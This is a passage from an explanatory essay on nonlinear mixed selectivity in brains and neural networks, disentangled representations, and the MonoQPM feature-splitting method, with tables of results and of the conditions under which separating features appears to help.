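w₁ + b ≤ 0 and w₂ + b ≤ 0,

which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both conditions.

Miller and Fusi solve the problem by adding one neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only when the first picture was A. In this notation, its activity can be x₃ = x₁x₂, which is 1 only for A followed by A′. The readout 1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₃ is then 1 for the related pairs and −1 for the others. A neuron that mixed the variables linearly, such as x₁ + x₂, wouldn't help, because the readout could already compute that sum.

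There are 16 ways to divide the four pairs into "respond" and "don't respond". A linear readout of the two separate neurons can produce 14 of them, and adding the third neuron makes all 16 possible. The advantage grows quickly with the number of variables. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), analysed recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex and found that neurons there mixed variables nonlinearly in highly varied ways. This mixing gave the population's activity many dimensions, and the number of dimensions fell sharply on trials where the animals made mistakes.

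Mixing can also make generalisation worse. Suppose a readout is trained to detect whether the second picture is A′, but only on trials that began with B. A new neuron for each of the four pairs would solve XOR, but the two neurons that fire after B are inactive after A, so nothing the readout has learned applies to trials that begin with A. The table compares four ways of representing the same pairs, for a linear readout trained by gradient descent from zero weights.

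| Neurons | Can a linear readout solve XOR? | Does learning after B transfer to A? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | No | Yes |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | No | Yes |
| One neuron for each pair | Yes | No |
| x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ | Yes | Yes |

Linear mixing doesn't change either result, as expected from the earlier argument about rotating features. Transfer depends on the second picture having a consistent direction in the activity, whatever the first picture was. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* applies a similar idea to real neurons, building on earlier work suggesting that linear mixed selectivity supports generalisation across conditions.

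The neurons that transfer worst in this example are also highly specific. A neuron that fires only for A followed by A′ is monosemantic if "A, then A′" counts as a concept, but not if only single pictures do. The neuroscience results show that a model sometimes needs neurons for combinations, and that relying on such neurons alone makes it harder to apply what it has learned to other situations. They don't show that polysemantic neurons are better.

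### How much mixing do brains use?

The balance between telling inputs apart and generalising depends on how selectively neurons fire. In *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) modelled neurons that mix their inputs through random connections. If each neuron responds to very few inputs, similar inputs activate different neurons and are easy to tell apart. But two noisy versions of the same input may also activate different neurons, which makes it harder to generalise. In the realistic cases they analysed, the best compromise was for a neuron to respond to about a tenth of inputs.

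Fruit flies face the same problem with smells. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers a fly in which each odour activates only one of the roughly 2,000 cells in the relevant brain area. The fly could recognise no more than about 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever the cell for that odour failed to fire. Some overlap between the cells that respond to different odours also helps the fly treat similar mixtures of chemicals alike. The review suggests that sparse but not extremely sparse activity may be a good balance.

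The best balance can depend on the task. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* extends theories that had mostly considered telling random stimuli apart to tasks where the output should change smoothly with the input, such as controlling a movement. For these tasks, the best code had substantially more active cells than the older theories predicted.

Brains may also change how they represent a task as they learn it. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* tracked neural activity over several days of training on a complex task. The activity was high-dimensional at first, with random nonlinear mixing, and became low-dimensional and more structured. The structured activity then supported generalisation of the learned rule to new stimuli. Separating every case early on and later keeping only the relevant variables would combine the benefits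 of both, but a correlation with learning doesn't show that the change caused the generalisation.

Mixing may not always reduce reliability. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes can represent information more reliably and efficiently, even if the readout isn't linear. In mice navigating by memory and sight, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* found that neurons selective for a single type of trial encoded an XOR variable accurately with relatively few cells. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear mixing in both brain areas it compared. The evidence from neuroscience is therefore stronger for the trade-off than for any one estimate of how much mixing brains use.

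### Do disentangled features handle new combinations?

Researchers tested similar ideas before the recent work on monosemanticity, including ways to discourage redundancy. Michael Cogswell and colleagues introduced DeCov in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015). DeCov is a penalty equal to the sum of the squared covariances of all pairs of neurons, so a pair with a covariance of 0.5 adds 0.25. DecPO later used a similar idea in preference training.

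Across several datasets and network designs, DeCov always reduced the gap between training and test performance. It almost always maintained or improved test performance, and often beat dropout. This is evidence that decorrelation can work as a regulariser, though not that monosemanticity helps.

Other researchers aimed for disentangled representations, in which each number represents one factor of an image, such as an object's colour, size or position. They mostly used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. They usually trained these networks to make the numbers more independent of each other.

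In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found no clear evidence that more disentangled representations needed fewer labelled examples for later tasks. They also proved that unlabelled data can't identify the right factors without further assumptions about the model and the data. For instance, if colour and size are independent and both follow the same bell curve, rotating the pair gives two mixed variables with the same distribution.

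The result depends on the task, however. Sjoerd van Steenkiste and colleagues (2019) trained 3,600 models to solve visual reasoning puzzles, using representations from 360 disentanglement models. Each puzzle requires working out which properties of the objects follow a rule across a grid of images. More disentangled representations led to faster learning from fewer examples. That fits the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues in which separated features helped when few factors mattered, data were scarce and the classifier favoured sparse solutions.

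A harder test is to leave some combinations of features out of training. A model might see hearts on the left and squares on both sides, but never a heart on the right. In *The role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Milton Montero and colleagues tested whether three types of variational autoencoder could rebuild images with the missing combinations, using two datasets. The models managed only weak forms of this generalisation, regardless of how disentangled their representations were.

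Montero and colleagues got the same result when they gave the image-generating part of the model perfectly separated factors. Even with shape and position encoded separately in its input, it couldn't reliably draw the new combination, so imperfect separation can't be the full explanation. The generating network also has to learn how shape and position combine to make an image, and nothing in the training images forces it to learn a rule that works for every combination. The linear readout in the memory task transferred because, unlike a flexible network, it could only add up separate contributions.

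*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2022), by Lukas Schott and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion for models that infer the factors from an image. The researchers trained more than 2,000 models using 17 methods, some with full supervision. They tested the models on new combinations of factors, values between those seen in training, and values outside that range. All the models struggled, and they did worse on more realistic images.

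However, when only one factor took an unfamiliar value, the models could usually still infer the others fairly well. For example, an object of an unfamiliar size might disrupt a model's estimate of its size but not its colour. Separated features could therefore help limit errors to the unfamiliar factor, even if they don't let a model extrapolate.

### MonoQPM

*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) splits an image classifier's features after training to try to improve both its interpretability and its predictions. It starts with an earlier model, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), whose final layer has a small number of features and usually links each class to no more than five. Each link has a weight of 1, so a class's score is the sum of its features.

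With 50 features and 200 bird species, each feature has to be shared by about 20 species. One feature may detect both gulls and sparrows. A photograph of a gull then raises the scores of all the sparrows linked to that feature, which is a form of interference.

MonoQPM looks for separate groups within each feature. It takes the correctly classified training images from the feature's classes and records how much of each earlier channel was active. It reduces each image's record to a single number, chosen to separate the classes. It then fits different numbers of bell curves to the results and uses a standard statistical criterion to decide how many concepts the feature contains. A class can belong to several concepts if enough of its images fit each one.

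For each feature in a new image, MonoQPM finds the highest-scoring class linked to that feature and treats that class's concept as the one present. The feature then stops adding to the scores of classes linked only to its other concepts. For example, if gulls and sparrows share a feature through different concepts and a gull class scores highest, the sparrow classes lose the points that feature gave them.

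This procedure leaves the top guess unchanged by design, so MonoQPM can't improve ordinary accuracy. Norrenbrock and colleagues instead measure the quality of prediction sets, which are lists of classes an image might belong to. A method called conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled images to choose how many classes to list, so that the list contains the right one at a chosen rate. A better classifier needs shorter lists to reach that rate. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's lists contained the right class 88% of the time and were 66% as long as the original QPM's.

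The table shows fuzziness, which sums a measure of how plausible each wrong class appears, so lower is better. The threshold method lists every class whose probability is high enough. The adaptive method adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability is high enough, which makes it more sensitive to small false scores. All models use ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Concepts per feature | Adaptive: QPM | Adaptive: MonoQPM | Adaptive: ordinary network | Threshold: QPM | Threshold: MonoQPM | Threshold: ordinary network |
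|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2.58 | 2.75 | 1.97 | 2.05 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| Cars | 2.38 | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.48 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Birds and cars | 2.64 | 3.82 | 2.69 | 3.05 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 4.93 | 20.46 | 16.45 | 5.49 | 9.73 | 9.33 | 2.15 |

Splitting features improved the interpretable model on every dataset. MonoQPM slightly beat the ordinary network by the adaptive method on the three smaller datasets, but the ordinary network was much better by the threshold method, and by both methods on ImageNet. Splitting features therefore didn't recover most of the performance lost by making the model interpretable. Rescaling a classifier's scores tends to improve its results by one method and worsen them by the other, so rescaling might also put the ordinary network ahead by the adaptive method.

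Rescaling QPM's scores didn't improve both measures at once, so MonoQPM's gains over QPM aren't just a change in confidence. But MonoQPM uses the model's top guess to decide which concept is present, and lowers the scores of classes unlike that guess. Grouping similar classes could shorten the lists even if the groups didn't match concepts inside the network. A much simpler method, which splits features by the similarity of their classes, achieved most of the improvement on the adaptive measure. Comparing both methods with random splits would show how much the choice of groups matters.

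The mixed dataset of birds and cars gives better evidence that the groups are meaningful. With three convolutional networks, MonoQPM separated birds from cars in every feature that had combined them, without information about which dataset an image came from. But birds and cars are easy to tell apart, so this doesn't establish that the finer groups are single concepts.

MonoQPM also works less well outside the networks it was designed for. On Swin, an image transformer that doesn't use ReLU, adaptive fuzziness fell from 1.56 to 1.38, but threshold fuzziness rose from 1.33 to 1.36 and the model's loss rose from 0.81 to 0.87. Splitting the features of an ImageNet model took nearly 12 hours and up to 300 gigabytes of memory. The main tests used familiar kinds of images, so they don't show whether the shorter lists stay reliable under distribution shift.

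### Which conditions have evidence behind them?

Together, these works suggest five conditions under which separating features should help. In the table, "shown" means a proof, a simulation or a direct test supports the condition in the setting named.

| Condition | Shown | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The model has room for the concepts it needs | In toy models, where extra units remove the loss of information | That large networks would then generalise better |
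| Labels are scarce or noisy, few concepts matter, and the classifier favours sparse solutions | In proofs and small simulations | That this explains gains in large networks |
| The answer depends on single concepts or their sum, not on combinations | For linear readouts, as in the XOR example | That it holds for deep networks, which can build combinations themselves |
| Concepts that usually occur together in training come apart later | In the cat-and-whiskers arithmetic | That trained networks behave the same way |
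| The separated concepts still apply to the new data | In single cases, such as the "living room" feature that failed in French | How often this decides the outcome |

Spare capacity can be a drawback when data is scarce. A larger set of features leaves room for separate concepts, but it also gives a classifier more ways to fit wrong labels. The second condition therefore includes a preference for sparse solutions.

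An experimenter could test several of these conditions at once by repeating the proposed comparison between separated features and a randomly rotated copy, using artificial images whose factors are known. One task would depend on a single factor, such as colour, and another on whether two factors match. Some combinations of factors would appear only in the test. Separated features should help most on the single-factor task when there are few labels and the classifier favours sparse solutions. If they helped equally on the matching task, or if the rotated copy did just as well throughout, the conditions in the table would need revising.
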